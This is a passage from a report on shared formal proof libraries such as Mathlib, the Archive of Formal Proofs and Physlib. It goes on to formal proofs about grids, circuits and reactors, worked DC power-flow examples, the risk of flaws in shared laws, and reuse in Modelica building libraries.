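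Yuyang Zhao "unbundled" these definitions, so a theorem now lists the algebra, the ordering and their compatibility as separate assumptions. Ten kinds of algebra and four of ordering now need fourteen definitions plus some statements of compatibility, and Lean can stop early if one of the searches fails. According to Baanen and colleagues, this cut search time by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. The theorems were also true under the old design, which contributors had preferred because it was shorter to write. It became a poor choice when a new version of Lean changed which searches were slow.

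A redesign like this breaks code that relies on the old definitions. When someone renames a theorem, Mathlib keeps the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. It handles renamed files similarly. This deprecation system covers the most common changes, but users still have to adapt their code to a deeper redesign by hand.

Mathlib also has dozens of linters, programs that scan code for likely problems. One flags assumptions that a proof never uses, which often means the theorem holds more generally than its author realised. Another flags proofs that are likely to break when someone adds an unrelated theorem. A prototype linter looks for risky subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so $2 - 5$ equals 0, and an author who forgets this can prove a correct theorem that means something other than intended. A modeller could make the same mistake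 when subtracting flows in a water network, and the kernel would accept the proof.

Finally, a maintainer has to approve every contribution. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, collected the histories of thousands of contributions. In 3,687 cases, an early version passed the automatic build checks, but its author revised it again before it entered the library. Reviewers ask whether a result is general enough, is in the right place and fits the definitions around it. Two leading contributors, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, have proposed a separate library for AI-written mathematics without this review. It would accept anything that compiles and, at each upgrade, delete every file that no longer does (proposal quoted in full in thequantummilkman, *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*).

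### Reviewers, repairs and the move to Lean 4

Review depends on a small group of people, many of them volunteers with other jobs. They were already in short supply in July 2022, when Commelin (2022), in *PSA*, told contributors that the review queue had shot up and that the maintainers were looking for a lasting solution. In August 2024, Tan (2024) noted in *Number of open PRs* that about 1,000 contributions were open. A year later, Baanen and colleagues put the number at about 1,500, with around 30 maintainers to make the final decisions.

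The review backlog is smaller than the number of open contributions, however. When Rothgang sorted the 1,000 in Tan's thread, only about 200 were ready for review. Another 230 or so were waiting for their authors, a similar number were unfinished, and about 150 depended on other contributions. The newest comparable figures come from a roadmap by the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library. Xie and colleagues cite it as reporting a backlog of roughly 300 contributions and a median wait of around two weeks. According to the roadmap, review is the main constraint on growth.

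Two weeks is not long for a volunteer project, but some contributions wait much longer. Baanen and colleagues reproduce a sample of the review dashboard in which a redesign of part of topology had been in review for 75 days. They also write that the number of maintainers is growing steadily, but Rothgang's own counts of 28 in January 2025 (Rothgang, 2025, in *Scaling mathlib*) and 26 in October suggest otherwise. Reviewers who cannot accept contributions themselves do some of the work. In the year before the paper, they approved about a third of the accepted contributions before a maintainer did.

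The largest single task was translating Mathlib's already proved theorems from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was in effect a new language and could not read Lean 3 files. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much as it could, and from late 2022 the community spent ten months correcting the rest, about a million lines, at roughly a dozen files a day. Where a faithful translation was impossible, the translators used a workaround and left a note. When they finished in the summer of 2023, there were well over 5,000 of these notes, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

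People who build on Mathlib pay as well. Lean has a new release every month, and Mathlib changes in between. Some evidence of what this does to users comes from Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, which describes an archive of separate Lean projects that AI agents keep up to date. Ilin reports how many projects stopped compiling at each of six upgrades:

| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that broke |
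|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

A project counts as broken even if its only fault is one renamed theorem, so the table measures how often projects need repairs, not how long the repairs take. Even so, at least half the projects would have needed repairs at four of the six upgrades.

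Another drawback of a single library is that anyone who uses a small part of it depends on much of the rest. Li and colleagues found that the median share of imported material that is used is 1.6%. Changing a central file can mean rechecking thousands of others, which discourages people from changing the core.

### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle's users organised their shared work differently. Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004 as a collection of separate entries, each with its own authors, definitions and style. Its *About* page compares it to a refereed journal, but Manuel Eberl, one of its editors, thinks it is closer to a data repository (Eberl, in *The Archive of Formal Proofs*). An editor reads each submission, but the requirements are low, and there is no guarantee that an entry takes the best approach or that its definitions match those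 in other entries. Even so, a decision typically takes between a few days and several weeks.

The archive promises that every entry will keep working. Isabelle's developers update all the entries whenever Isabelle changes, and authors may add to their own entries as long as they don't break others that depend on them (*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, 2019). Keeping entries working takes many small repairs. In *AFP statistics*, Nipkow (2017) estimated that people eventually modify half the lines in an entry, though Makarius (2017), Isabelle's main engineer, replied that many of these changes are trivial. Work outside the archive tends to decay unless a company or a large research group maintains it. Eberl's example is Jeremy Avigad's formal proof of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. The proof suffered "bit rot", the programmers' term for code that stops working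 as the software it depends on changes.

Maintaining entries has not led to much reuse between them. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, examined all 215 entries as of April 2015 and found that 106 neither imported another entry nor were imported by one. Nine other entries used the most popular one, a framework for data structures such as sets and maps. The archive has since grown to 1,024 entries, and 18 now use that framework, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* page. The most used entry is now a small one about positions in lists, with 26 users. Eberl said in 2025 that most entries still had no users.

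The comparison with Mathlib isn't entirely fair. About two-thirds of the archive's entries in 2015 were about computer science, and someone who verifies one algorithm may not expect anyone to build on the result. Such an entry is more like a project that uses Mathlib than a part of Mathlib. A small group of developers also curates a library that comes with Isabelle, and most of the sharing happens there. In 2015 the library's most popular file had 20 users in the archive, while the archive's own most popular entry had nine. Blanchette and colleagues point out that the library is older and contains the most fundamental material, so curation is only part of the explanation.

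The archive's users run into the problems one would expect without shared definitions. *An Evaluation of the Archive of Formal Proofs* (MacKenzie, Fleuriot and Vaughan, 2021) reports a survey of 30 users. One complained of many redundant formalisations of graphs, with no obvious way to choose between them. Another could not tell whether their own contributions duplicated existing work. Eberl says general results about polynomials in several variables are scattered across half a dozen entries on other subjects, so anyone who needs them must import an unrelated entry or copy them. According to Eberl, the problem is bad, but not bad enough for anyone to clean it up.

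Each user leaves the cleanup to someone else, just as the four firms wait for one another to build a library. Mathlib's reviewers prevent some of the mess by asking for changes before a contribution is merged, while its author still has a reason to make them.

### What depends on mathematics being timeless and unowned

Mathlib's parts fit together better than the archive's, probably because of its shared definitions, its general statements and its maintainers' willingness to make people rewrite their work. Openness and permanence can't explain the difference, since both collections have permissive licences and the theorems in both will stay true. A library of grid or process models could copy all three of Mathlib's practices if it had reviewers who know both the engineering and the proof assistant. Such reviewers may be scarce, since Mathlib has only about 30 maintainers for all of mathematics.

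The timelessness of mathematics matters more for upkeep. When someone changes a definition in Mathlib, the proofs that depend on it stop compiling, and the computer lists every one that needs repair. A change in the world produces no such list. If households install solar panels, an old model of their local grid will still compile and its proofs will still be valid, but its predictions will be wrong. Someone has to notice this by comparing the model with measurements. The maintainers of a model library would therefore have to keep the files working as the language changes, as Mathlib's maintainers do, and also keep the models accurate as the world changes. The second job is small for general mathematics and for the physical law of a power line, but much larger for system models and site data.

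The lack of owners matters most for redesign. Zhao could unbundle ordered algebra, and the community could move a million lines to Lean 4, because the licence allowed anyone to edit every affected file. If three vendors each kept a third of the library private, no one could see what a new definition would break, and each vendor would have a reason to resist any change it had to pay for. Baanen and colleagues already see a milder form of this problem in open projects outside Mathlib, where contributing results back may become impossible if keeping up with Mathlib's changes is too much work.

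Users who keep their code private can still benefit from an open library. Eberl mentions that Apple and Amazon's cloud business have Isabelle projects that Isabelle's developers know little about. These companies can import the public library, but its developers can't test changes against code they have never seen, so the companies have to fix whatever those changes break. An electricity company could similarly build a private model of its network on open mathematics and component laws.

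## From proved mathematics to proved models of physical systems

An electricity company that wanted to build its private model on open component laws would have to search for them. Mathlib has much of the general mathematics, but the laws describing how lines, circuits and reactors behave are formalized mostly in small projects, which use several proof assistants and seldom import anything from one another.

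### Physlib and its coverage

Physlib's contributors want it to do for physics in Lean what Mathlib does for mathematics. They formed it by merging two earlier projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. Krippendorf and colleagues, one of whom started Physlib, say it covers basic material in areas such as electromagnetism, along with developments in string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Little of this apart from the electromagnetism would help anyone who runs a power grid or a chemical plant.

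Physlib's design suits engineering better than its contents do. A contributor can start from the equations of one model and prove what follows from them, because Physlib doesn't require all of physics to follow from a single set of axioms. Someone else can later derive those equations from a deeper theory. An engineer could prove things about an electrical transformer without first deriving its behavior from quantum mechanics. Contributors state the physical assumptions of each theorem as conditions. Lean would also let them declare an assumption as a new axiom, but this is dangerous in a shared library because if two contributors' axioms contradicted each other, anyone who imported both could prove any statement.

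Reviewers of Physlib's core library look for good documentation, readable code and reusable results. A second layer, PhyslibAlpha, accepts work after a lighter review. The Mathlib Initiative now pays people to help with Mathlib's reviews, but Physlib has no equivalent.

Two groups have given their libraries nearly the same name. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a separate library called PhysLib, with units of measurement, a fairly full treatment of mechanics, and five other topics mostly left for later contributors. The group also measured how much the library helps AI models prove 200 statements from textbooks and competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5% of them with the library and 7.5% without it, but even with the library it proved none of the 34 hardest. This is rare direct evidence that a physics library saves work, but it overstates the benefit because the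 group had written the statements in PhysLib's own vocabulary.

### Control theory, circuits and reactors

The work closest to a general engineering library is in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a desired state. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents an open-source library with three main results, including Lyapunov's theorem and LaSalle's invariance principle. Lyapunov's theorem uses a quantity $V$, similar to an energy, that is zero in the desired states, positive everywhere else and never increases as the system runs. If such a quantity exists and a mild technical condition holds, a system that starts close enough to the desired states stays close to them. LaSalle's invariance principle can show in some cases that the system also converges to those states.

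The third result, the small-gain theorem, would be especially useful to people who build models from other people's parts. The gain of a system is a limit on how much it amplifies a signal. If two systems with gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ feed into each other, and disturbances of size $e_1$ and $e_2$ enter at their inputs, then the signal $u_1$ going into the first system satisfies

$$\|u_1\| \le \frac{\|e_1\| + \gamma_2\|e_2\|}{1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2},$$

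provided that $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$ (the full theorem also allows each system a constant offset). A controller with gain 0.5 and a plant with gain 1.5 have a product of 0.75, so the loop magnifies a disturbance at the controller's input at most fourfold. One company could prove the first gain and another company the second, and neither would have to see inside the other's system.

Others had already proved LaSalle's principle in the proof assistant Rocq and the small-gain theorem in Isabelle, as separate projects. Doll and Shames put both in one library, and Mathlib's abstractions let them state results very generally. Their Lyapunov theorem applies to single states and sets of states, and to systems that change continuously, in steps, or both, which would include the water tank with its controller. But they had to write their own definition of one class of functions, and Mathlib still has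 no theorem guaranteeing that a differential equation has a solution for all time. Without it, they can't yet fully prove that a resting point of a differential equation is stable. Their worked examples are still simple, such as $\dot{x} = -rx$.

Circuit theory is at an earlier stage. Zhang and Pong (2026), in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*, formalise one circuit, a resistor and a capacitor in series that let slow signals through and block fast ones. They first prove the voltage-divider rule: when two components with finite impedances $z_1$ and $z_2$ are in series, the second gets the fraction $z_2/(z_1+z_2)$ of the input voltage (impedance is resistance generalised to alternating current). They then apply the rule to a resistor and a capacitor and derive how the circuit responds at every frequency. Others could reuse the rule for a different pair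 of components but not for three, because Zhang and Pong have no general way to describe how components connect. They haven't yet released their code. Although Pong is one of Physlib's maintainers, they didn't build on Physlib, partly because its electromagnetic theory isn't developed enough.

For chemical reactors, most of the work uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems such as the water tank with its controller. *Formal verification of isothermal chemical reactors* (Feyzishendi, Hamer and colleagues, 2025) begins with a closed tank in which a substance A turns into a substance B. The concentrations follow $A' = -kA$ and $B' = kA$, where $k$ sets the speed of the reaction. The researchers wanted to prove that $B$ never exceeds $A_0 + B_0$, the total at the start. This is obvious to a chemist, but KeYmaera X would have taken impractically long to prove it unaided. The researchers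 had to suggest an invariant, a quantity that stays constant while the reaction runs. They used the total $A + B$, whose rate of change is $-kA + kA = 0$. They also had to show that $A$ stays positive, so they added an artificial variable $y$ that grows just fast enough to keep $Ay^2$ equal to 1. Since $y^2$ is positive, $A$ must be too, so $B$ stays below the total.

The same approach worked for reactions in series and in parallel and for the Michaelis–Menten model of enzymes, which has no known exact solution. It failed for the stirred tanks that many plants use, where feed flows in and product flows out. The total in such a tank is not constant, and Feyzishendi and colleagues found no useful invariant to replace it. They could prove limits only after restricting the parameters to numerical ranges. In one of their examples, a tank starts with a total of 5 moles per litre and takes in feed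 at 10 moles per litre. With the example's values, the product settles at about 9.1 moles per litre, above the limit of 5 for a closed tank.

For this simple reaction with a steady feed, a usable limit does exist. Adding the two equations gives $(A+B)' = \frac{q}{V}(T_{in} - (A+B))$, where $q$ is the flow rate, $V$ the volume and $T_{in}$ the total concentration of the feed. The total therefore moves towards the feed's concentration and never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $T_{in}$, which here is 10. A shared library could provide this small lemma to every later user.

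Feyzishendi and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose and that the method doesn't seem to scale to large networks of reactions. They also hold the temperature constant, which excludes runaway reactions, where heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction produces more heat. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) includes heat, but its proofs replace the true heat equation with a linear approximation and use a controller that can stop the reaction instantly. The proofs are reusable because they leave the properties of the reaction and the reactor as symbols, so a user can apply them to many reactors by changing the values, without any new proof.

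The largest example of reuse in chemistry is a Lean proof in *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026) that a class of reaction networks settles into a single equilibrium. About 7,900 of the proof's roughly 9,300 lines were copied from an earlier formalisation by OpenAI and modified, rather than imported from a library, so later improvements to the original won't reach the copy. The theorem requires every reaction to balance its reverse at equilibrium, which generally isn't the case in a plant with a continuous feed.

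### Three buses and three lines

No project above models a power grid, but the simplest useful grid model requires little mathematics. *Power Flow* (Brown and Neumann, 2025) describes the goal as finding the flow in each line from the power that enters and leaves at each point of the network, called a bus. Despite its name, the "DC" power-flow model is a simplification for ordinary alternating-current grids. According to *DC Power Flow*, in the documentation for the energy-modelling program ESFEX, the model assumes that voltages are close to their nominal value, that lines have negligible resistance compared with their reactance (their opposition to changes in current), and that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. The angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one bus is ahead of the voltage at another.

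Under these assumptions, the power that flows from bus $i$ to bus $j$ is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle at bus $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance. The model also requires the power that enters each bus to equal the power that leaves it.

Suppose three buses are joined in a triangle by lines of reactance 0.1. A generator puts 0.9 units of power in at bus 1, a town takes 0.9 out at bus 3, and nothing enters or leaves at bus 2. Only differences in angle matter, so let $\theta_3 = 0$. Whatever flows into bus 2 has to flow out again, so $10(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = 10\theta_2$, which makes $\theta_2$ half of $\theta_1$. At bus 1, the two outgoing flows have to add up to 0.9:

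$$10\,\theta_1 + 10\left(\theta_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1\right) = 0.9.$$

So $\theta_1 = 0.06$ and $\theta_2 = 0.03$ radians. The direct line carries 0.6, and the path through bus 2 carries 0.3. If each line can safely carry 0.7, the grid meets its specification.

If a storm takes out the direct line, all 0.9 units have to go through bus 2, and both remaining lines exceed their limit. A proof that covers only the intact grid would still be correct, but it would not protect the town. Leaving the transfer as a symbol $P$ gives a more useful theorem. With all lines working, the direct line carries two-thirds of $P$, so the grid is safe up to $P = 1.05$. After the loss of any one line, at least one remaining line carries all of $P$, so the grid is safe only up to 0.7. An AI controller given only the first limit could run the grid at 1.05, and losing any one line would then put a remaining line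 50% over its limit.

Larger grids use the same two rules in matrix form. Let $K$ be the incidence matrix, which records the buses that each line connects, and let $B$ be the diagonal matrix of inverse reactances. PyPSA's *Linear power flow*, part of the documentation of a power-system modelling package, builds the calculation on the product $KBK^T$, which mathematicians call a weighted Laplacian. If $p$ lists the power injected at each bus, then $p = KBK^T\theta$. In the triangle,

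$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0\\-0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}20&-10&-10\\-10&20&-10\\-10&-10&20\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.06\\0.03\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse, because adding the same amount to every angle leaves the flows unchanged. In a connected network, this is the only ambiguity in the angles, and engineers remove it by fixing the angle at one bus, as with bus 3 in the example.

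### What the same lemmas do for circuits, pipes and freight

In *On the Formalization of Network Topology Matrices in HOL* (2026), Aksoy, Rashid and colleagues prove many of the facts about this matrix that a grid library would need. They work in Isabelle and describe resistor circuits, where current replaces power, voltage replaces the angle, and resistance replaces reactance. Under Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage difference divided by the resistance, which has the same form as the DC flow law. They prove that the currents leaving a node sum to the corresponding entry of the Laplacian times the voltages. The same proof would show that the grid's injections equal $KBK^T\theta$.

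They also prove a result about Kron reduction, a method for removing nodes from a network while preserving how the remaining nodes behave. Under stated conditions, the reduced matrix is again a Laplacian, so other theorems about Laplacians still apply to it. Removing bus 2 from the triangle leaves buses 1 and 3 with a single line of inverse reactance 15 between them. Dividing 0.9 by 15 gives an angle difference of 0.06, as before. But the single line carries all 0.9 units, so an engineer can't tell from the reduced model that the direct line carries 0.6 of them in the full network. Checking the 0.7 limit against the reduced model would give a false alarm, and in other networks the same check could miss a real overload.

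The same theorems apply to pipe networks if flow is proportional to the pressure difference, as it is when the flow is slow and smooth. In a typical water main, the pressure drop grows roughly with the square of the flow, so the linear law is accurate only for small changes around one operating point. The lemmas about the matrix carry over to pipes unchanged, but they are useful over a different range.

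Freight has less in common with power grids. Conservation of flow still holds, because goods that enter a depot must either leave it or stay in stock, but freight has no equivalent of voltage angle or pressure. A dispatcher decides how much to send by each route.

| | Power grid (DC model) | Resistor circuit | Linearised pipes | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Power | Current | Water | Goods |
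| What divides it between routes | Angles | Voltages | Pressures | A dispatcher |
| Conservation at each node | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting stock |
| Inputs and outputs determine every flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the triangle's three lines were roads with a capacity of 0.7 each, a dispatcher could fill both routes and deliver 1.4 units. The intact power grid can deliver only 1.05, because the voltage angles always make the flow on the direct line twice the flow through bus 2. The two networks behave alike once they lose the direct link, because only one route is left and conservation alone puts the whole 0.9 on it. A library that proved the outage result from conservation alone could offer it to freight planners as well, but they could not use a proof that relied on the angles. How much others can reuse therefore depends on how the first team chose to prove the result.

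Freight models also need their own theorems about the most a network can carry. Isabelle has had the max-flow min-cut theorem, one of the main results, for some time. In Lean, Reservoir's *Construction of a Flow Equivalent Forest in Lean 4* describes a project that simplifies an undirected network to one without loops while preserving the maximum flow between every pair of nodes. This is the freight counterpart to Kron reduction, but it preserves capacities rather than angles, so neither method can replace the other.

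### How far this is from a usable library

An engineer proving the three-bus result in Lean today could not import Aksoy and colleagues' theorems, because they are written in Isabelle. According to Aksoy and colleagues, Mathlib's own Laplacian covers only simple graphs, which have no weights and at most one line between any two buses. That would be enough for the triangle, where every line has the same reactance and the grid's matrix is ten times the unweighted Laplacian. It would not be enough if one line had a different reactance, or if two lines connected the same pair of buses, as they often do in real grids.

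AI could quickly supply the missing mathematics, since it is already good at proving stated theorems. A working grid library would also need the full alternating-current equations, models of generators and their controls, a systematic treatment of outages, and a way to load an operator's data. It would have to combine the network theorems in Isabelle with the stability theorems in Lean, and covering a chemical plant would mean including reactor proofs in KeYmaera X as well. Someone would have to choose one set of definitions for all of it. Krippendorf and colleagues consider AI weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems, because judging a definition requires understanding the whole project and no compiler can check the result.

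Another gap lies between proofs and numerical software. Theorems in Lean are usually about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while the programs used in control rooms round their numbers. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, partly solved this problem for molecular simulations by writing functions that work with both real and rounded numbers. They proved the mathematics for real numbers and ran the rounded version, whose results matched benchmarks from NIST, the US standards institute. But they did not account for rounding errors, so the proof does not bound the difference between the two versions.

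The evidence so far supports a modest form of the accumulation view. General mathematics transfers well from Mathlib to engineering, and the theory of weighted networks would clearly serve several industries. But most of the projects are demonstrations, and nobody has yet shown that an infrastructure operator saved money by importing results another operator had proved.

### Correct proofs about the wrong grid

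Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions about a proof in physics. A proof assistant can check whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Deciding whether the statement expresses what the physicist meant takes expert judgment, and deciding whether its assumptions fit the system in question takes evidence from the real system.

A capacitor shows how easily the second can go wrong. At a frequency $\omega$, a capacitor of size $C$ has impedance $1/(j\omega C)$, where $j$ is the square root of $-1$. At zero frequency, a real capacitor blocks the current completely, so its impedance is infinite, and the formula divides by zero. But Lean defines 1/0 as 0, because it requires every division to have an answer. If Zhang and Pong had typed in the textbook formula, their capacitor would have become a perfect conductor at zero frequency. The voltage-divider rule would then have given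 an output of 0 where the real circuit gives the full input voltage, and Lean would have accepted the proof. They avoided the error by defining an open circuit as a separate case.

The three-bus grid raises the third question. With equal voltages and no resistance, the power on a line is $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)/x_{ij}$, and the DC model replaces the sine with the angle difference itself. On the direct line, where the difference is 0.06 radians, the error is about 0.06%. At 0.5 radians it is about 4%, which could change whether a line is within its limit. A library could include this error as a theorem. For an angle difference $\delta$ between 0 and 0.5 radians, $\sin\delta$ lies between $0.958\delta$ and $\delta$, so an engineer could use both bounds in a safety proof. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that physicists rarely write such conditions down and that formalisation would force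 them to.

In the example, ignoring resistance would cause a larger error than approximating the sine. If each line had a resistance of 0.01, a tenth of its reactance, the direct line would lose roughly $0.01 \times 0.6^2 = 0.0036$ units as heat. That is 0.6% of its flow, or ten times the error from the sine. The DC model gives a loss of zero. The documentation of surge-dc, a program that solves the model, warns that every voltage in the results is also exactly 1, because the model assumes the voltages instead of computing them. A specification that voltages stay within 5% of nominal would therefore hold in every run of the model, however badly the AI behaved.

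Reusing a theorem under a new interpretation can cause the same kind of trouble. Aksoy and colleagues prove that the heat from a resistor circuit equals $v^T L v$, where $v$ lists the voltages and $L$ is the Laplacian. The mathematics would also allow an engineer to apply this theorem to the grid's angles, which gives 0.054 for the triangle. The DC model has no losses, so that number is not heat, but the theorem's name would still include "power dissipation".

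Simplifications that work nearly everywhere can still fail. *Population-Induced Phase Transitions and the Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2019) describes a reaction network whose behaviour depends on how many molecules it starts with. With fewer than $2^{35}$ molecules, about 34 billion, it provably ends with a majority of the kind the paper calls blue. Simulation, model checking (an automatic search through a system's possible states) and differential equations all gave the wrong verdict, because each requires either a smaller system or a continuous approximation. A proof in Isabelle that counted molecules in whole numbers and covered every population size gave the right one. The researchers designed the network to behave this way, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

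Formalisation has also exposed mistakes that experts missed. Krippendorf and colleagues cite the case of a widely used 2006 particle physics paper. When Tooby-Smith formalised its stability condition in Lean, the condition turned out to overlook some edge cases. Writing out every assumption gives people something specific to check, and the amount can be small. To know what *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* proves, a reader has to check fewer than sixty lines of definitions and statement on top of Mathlib. Lean's kernel checks the other 9,000 or so. This is encouraging for shared libraries, because human attention is scarce. A grid model would need many more definitions, though, some about equipment that few reviewers know.

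### Fifty components and one shared flaw

Suppose a grid model has fifty components, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Raising that to 90% would require each component to have about a 99.8% chance of being right. Checking components one at a time to an ordinary standard is therefore not enough for a large model, even if every proof is perfect.

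If the fifty components reuse only five laws, the chance that all the laws are right is about 95%, though the site data can still be wrong in fifty places. However, a flaw in one law affects every component that uses it and every company that imports it.

If a hundred grid operators each write their own version of a physical law for power lines, and each version has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number of flawed grids is one. If they share one version with the same chance of a flaw, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no grid is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The second distribution is worse for a safety case, because neighbouring grids can help when one grid fails but not when they all fail at once, and an attacker who found the flaw could use it everywhere.

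In return, the shared law can have many more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has an even chance of noticing a flaw. If a private law has a 0.5% chance of still being flawed after one review, the expected number of flawed grids among the hundred operators is 0.5. After five independent reviews, a shared law has about a 0.03% chance of being flawed, and the expected number is 0.03. Sharing therefore reduces the expected number of flawed grids about sixteenfold, and the chance of a simultaneous failure is small.

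That argument depends mostly on the reviewers being independent. Five reviewers who learned the same approximation from the same textbook may all overlook the same thing, in which case they are worth little more than one. They may also review less carefully if they know others have looked. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that when AI produces a proof quickly, there is little pressure on anyone to read it, and that huge repositories now exist in which people have checked almost none of the definitions. They describe two ways to build trust in a definition. It can come from authority, meaning that someone other than the author has reviewed the definition, or from reuse, since a wrong definition is likely to cause trouble somewhere as more people prove things with it. Many physics projects deliberately apply the second by requiring a new definition to come with lemmas that test it, such as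 its known special cases and limits. AI is good at producing such tests, so it could strengthen trust by reuse, although its speed weakens trust by authority.

For infrastructure, the best independent check is probably the equipment itself. Every operator who imports the power-line law can compare its predictions with the flows on real lines, and many operators would do so under different conditions. An error in the law's predictions for everyday operation should come to light quickly, as long as operators report it. Sharing therefore looks like the safer choice for laws that users test constantly.

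The choice is less clear for rare events, such as the minutes after several lines fail together. Few operators will have measurements from such an event, so a shared flaw could go unnoticed for years even if the proof is valid and many users are satisfied. For the parts of a model that cover these events, it would be worth paying a second team to write its own version without seeing the first, because any disagreement between the two would show that at least one is wrong.

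## What Modelica, process-simulation and logistics libraries show about reuse

Engineers shared simulation models of pumps, circuits and heat exchangers long before anyone tried to share proofs about them. Many use Modelica, an open language that describes physical systems with equations. Its main ideas go back to Hilding Elmqvist's 1978 PhD thesis at Lund University. In 1996 Elmqvist and others began to unify several competing languages, and they released Modelica 1.0 in 1997. According to IEA EBC Annex 60's *Activity 1.1*, a chapter by building-energy researchers, the main reason for unifying the languages was that modelling depends on reusing stored knowledge. That was difficult while each vendor, and nearly every PhD thesis on modelling, had its own language.

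### Joining two parts of a wall

In Modelica, a modeller writes equations and a compiler decides which variables to solve for, whereas in most programming languages the modeller writes instructions that compute outputs from inputs. For example, the Standard Library's thermal conductor, a part that carries heat without storing it, uses the equation $Q = G\,\Delta T$, where $Q$ is the heat flow in watts, $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference between the two ends and $G$ is the conductance.

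Each end of the conductor has a connector with two variables, a temperature and a heat flow. When a user joins two connectors, Modelica adds one equation that sets their temperatures equal and another that makes the heat flows into the two parts sum to zero, so any heat that leaves one part enters the other.

Suppose a wall consists of insulation with a conductance of 5 watts per degree and brick with a conductance of 20. The room is at 20°C and the air outside is at 0°C. If $T$ is the temperature where the insulation meets the brick, the two laws and the connection give

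$$Q_1 = 5\,(20 - T), \qquad Q_2 = 20\,(T - 0), \qquad Q_1 = Q_2.$$

So $T$ is 4°C and the wall loses 80 watts. If the engineer instead knows the heat flow, because a heater supplies 100 watts, and wants the room temperature, the same two components give 25°C. If someone had written the conductor as instructions for computing heat from temperatures, the second question would have needed another version of it.

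Connectors for other domains follow the same pattern, with voltage and current, position and force, or pressure and mass flow in place of temperature and heat. Freight fits less well because it has no counterpart to temperature or voltage. Modelica requires a model to have as many equations as unknowns, so a modeller would have to specify how the dispatcher chooses between routes before a model of a road network could run.

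Most of the evidence on how much work reuse saves comes from people who favour it. Michael Wetter of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) compared a building model in C++ with one in Modelica. The Modelica version took a fifth to a tenth of the development time, saving about a year, and needed 6,000 lines of code instead of 24,000. But Wetter compared two languages rather than teams with and without a library, so his result doesn't show how much a library saves per application, which a funder would need to know.

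### The Standard Library and the libraries sold beside it

The Modelica Association, a non-profit organisation, maintains the language and a free Standard Library. Politecnico di Milano's *Modelica* puts the library at about 1,600 components for mechanical, electrical, magnetic, thermal, fluid and control systems. Its 3-Clause BSD licence lets companies build it into products they sell. According to the association's *Release of Modelica Standard Library Version 4.1.0* (2025), the latest version added 17 components, and users of version 4.0.0 could upgrade without converting their own models.

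Companies sell many models built on this free layer. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Libraries* lists 59 commercial libraries, 18 of them by Modelon. Claytex sells a vehicle library that extends the Association's open templates for joining the parts of a car, and its motorsport customers include Formula 1 teams. Bosch Rexroth offers tested models of its hydraulic products with the parameters already filled in. This fits the private-provision view, since the sellers recover their costs from specialised models and product data, but it is not a reason to close the general component laws, which have stayed open for decades while these businesses grew.

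The free libraries overlap, and not all are still maintained. The Modelica Association's *impact libraries* page lists at least six for electrical power systems. One of these, the iTesla Power System Library, had its last release in 2017. Its open licence allowed a research group to copy it and develop the copy as OpenIPSL, and the group published a new version in February 2026. In 2025 JuliaHub released Dyad, a language similar to Modelica. *Rumoca* (Condie, Woodbury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dyad's openly licensed component libraries are meant to replace the Modelica Standard Library over time. If both stay in use, modellers will again have duplicate versions of basic components such as resistors.

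### How four building libraries came to share a core

By 2012, five groups had each written a Modelica library for simulating buildings and their heating, cooling and ventilation. The groups were LBNL, RWTH Aachen University, the Berlin University of the Arts (UdK), KU Leuven and the Swedish software company EQUA. Wetter, Fuchs and colleagues report in *IEA EBC Annex 60 Modelica Library* that the groups had duplicated a significant amount of work, and that their libraries were difficult to use together and in some cases incompatible. Using the same language did not prevent this, because each group had chosen its own conventions for the components.

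The groups met through Annex 60, a project of 38 institutes from 16 countries under the International Energy Agency, which ran from June 2012 to June 2017. At a meeting in Aachen in March 2013, participants hesitated to open their proprietary code. They changed their minds as they saw how much duplicate work they could avoid. LBNL's library was already open source, and Aachen, Berlin and Leuven opened theirs by the end of 2014.

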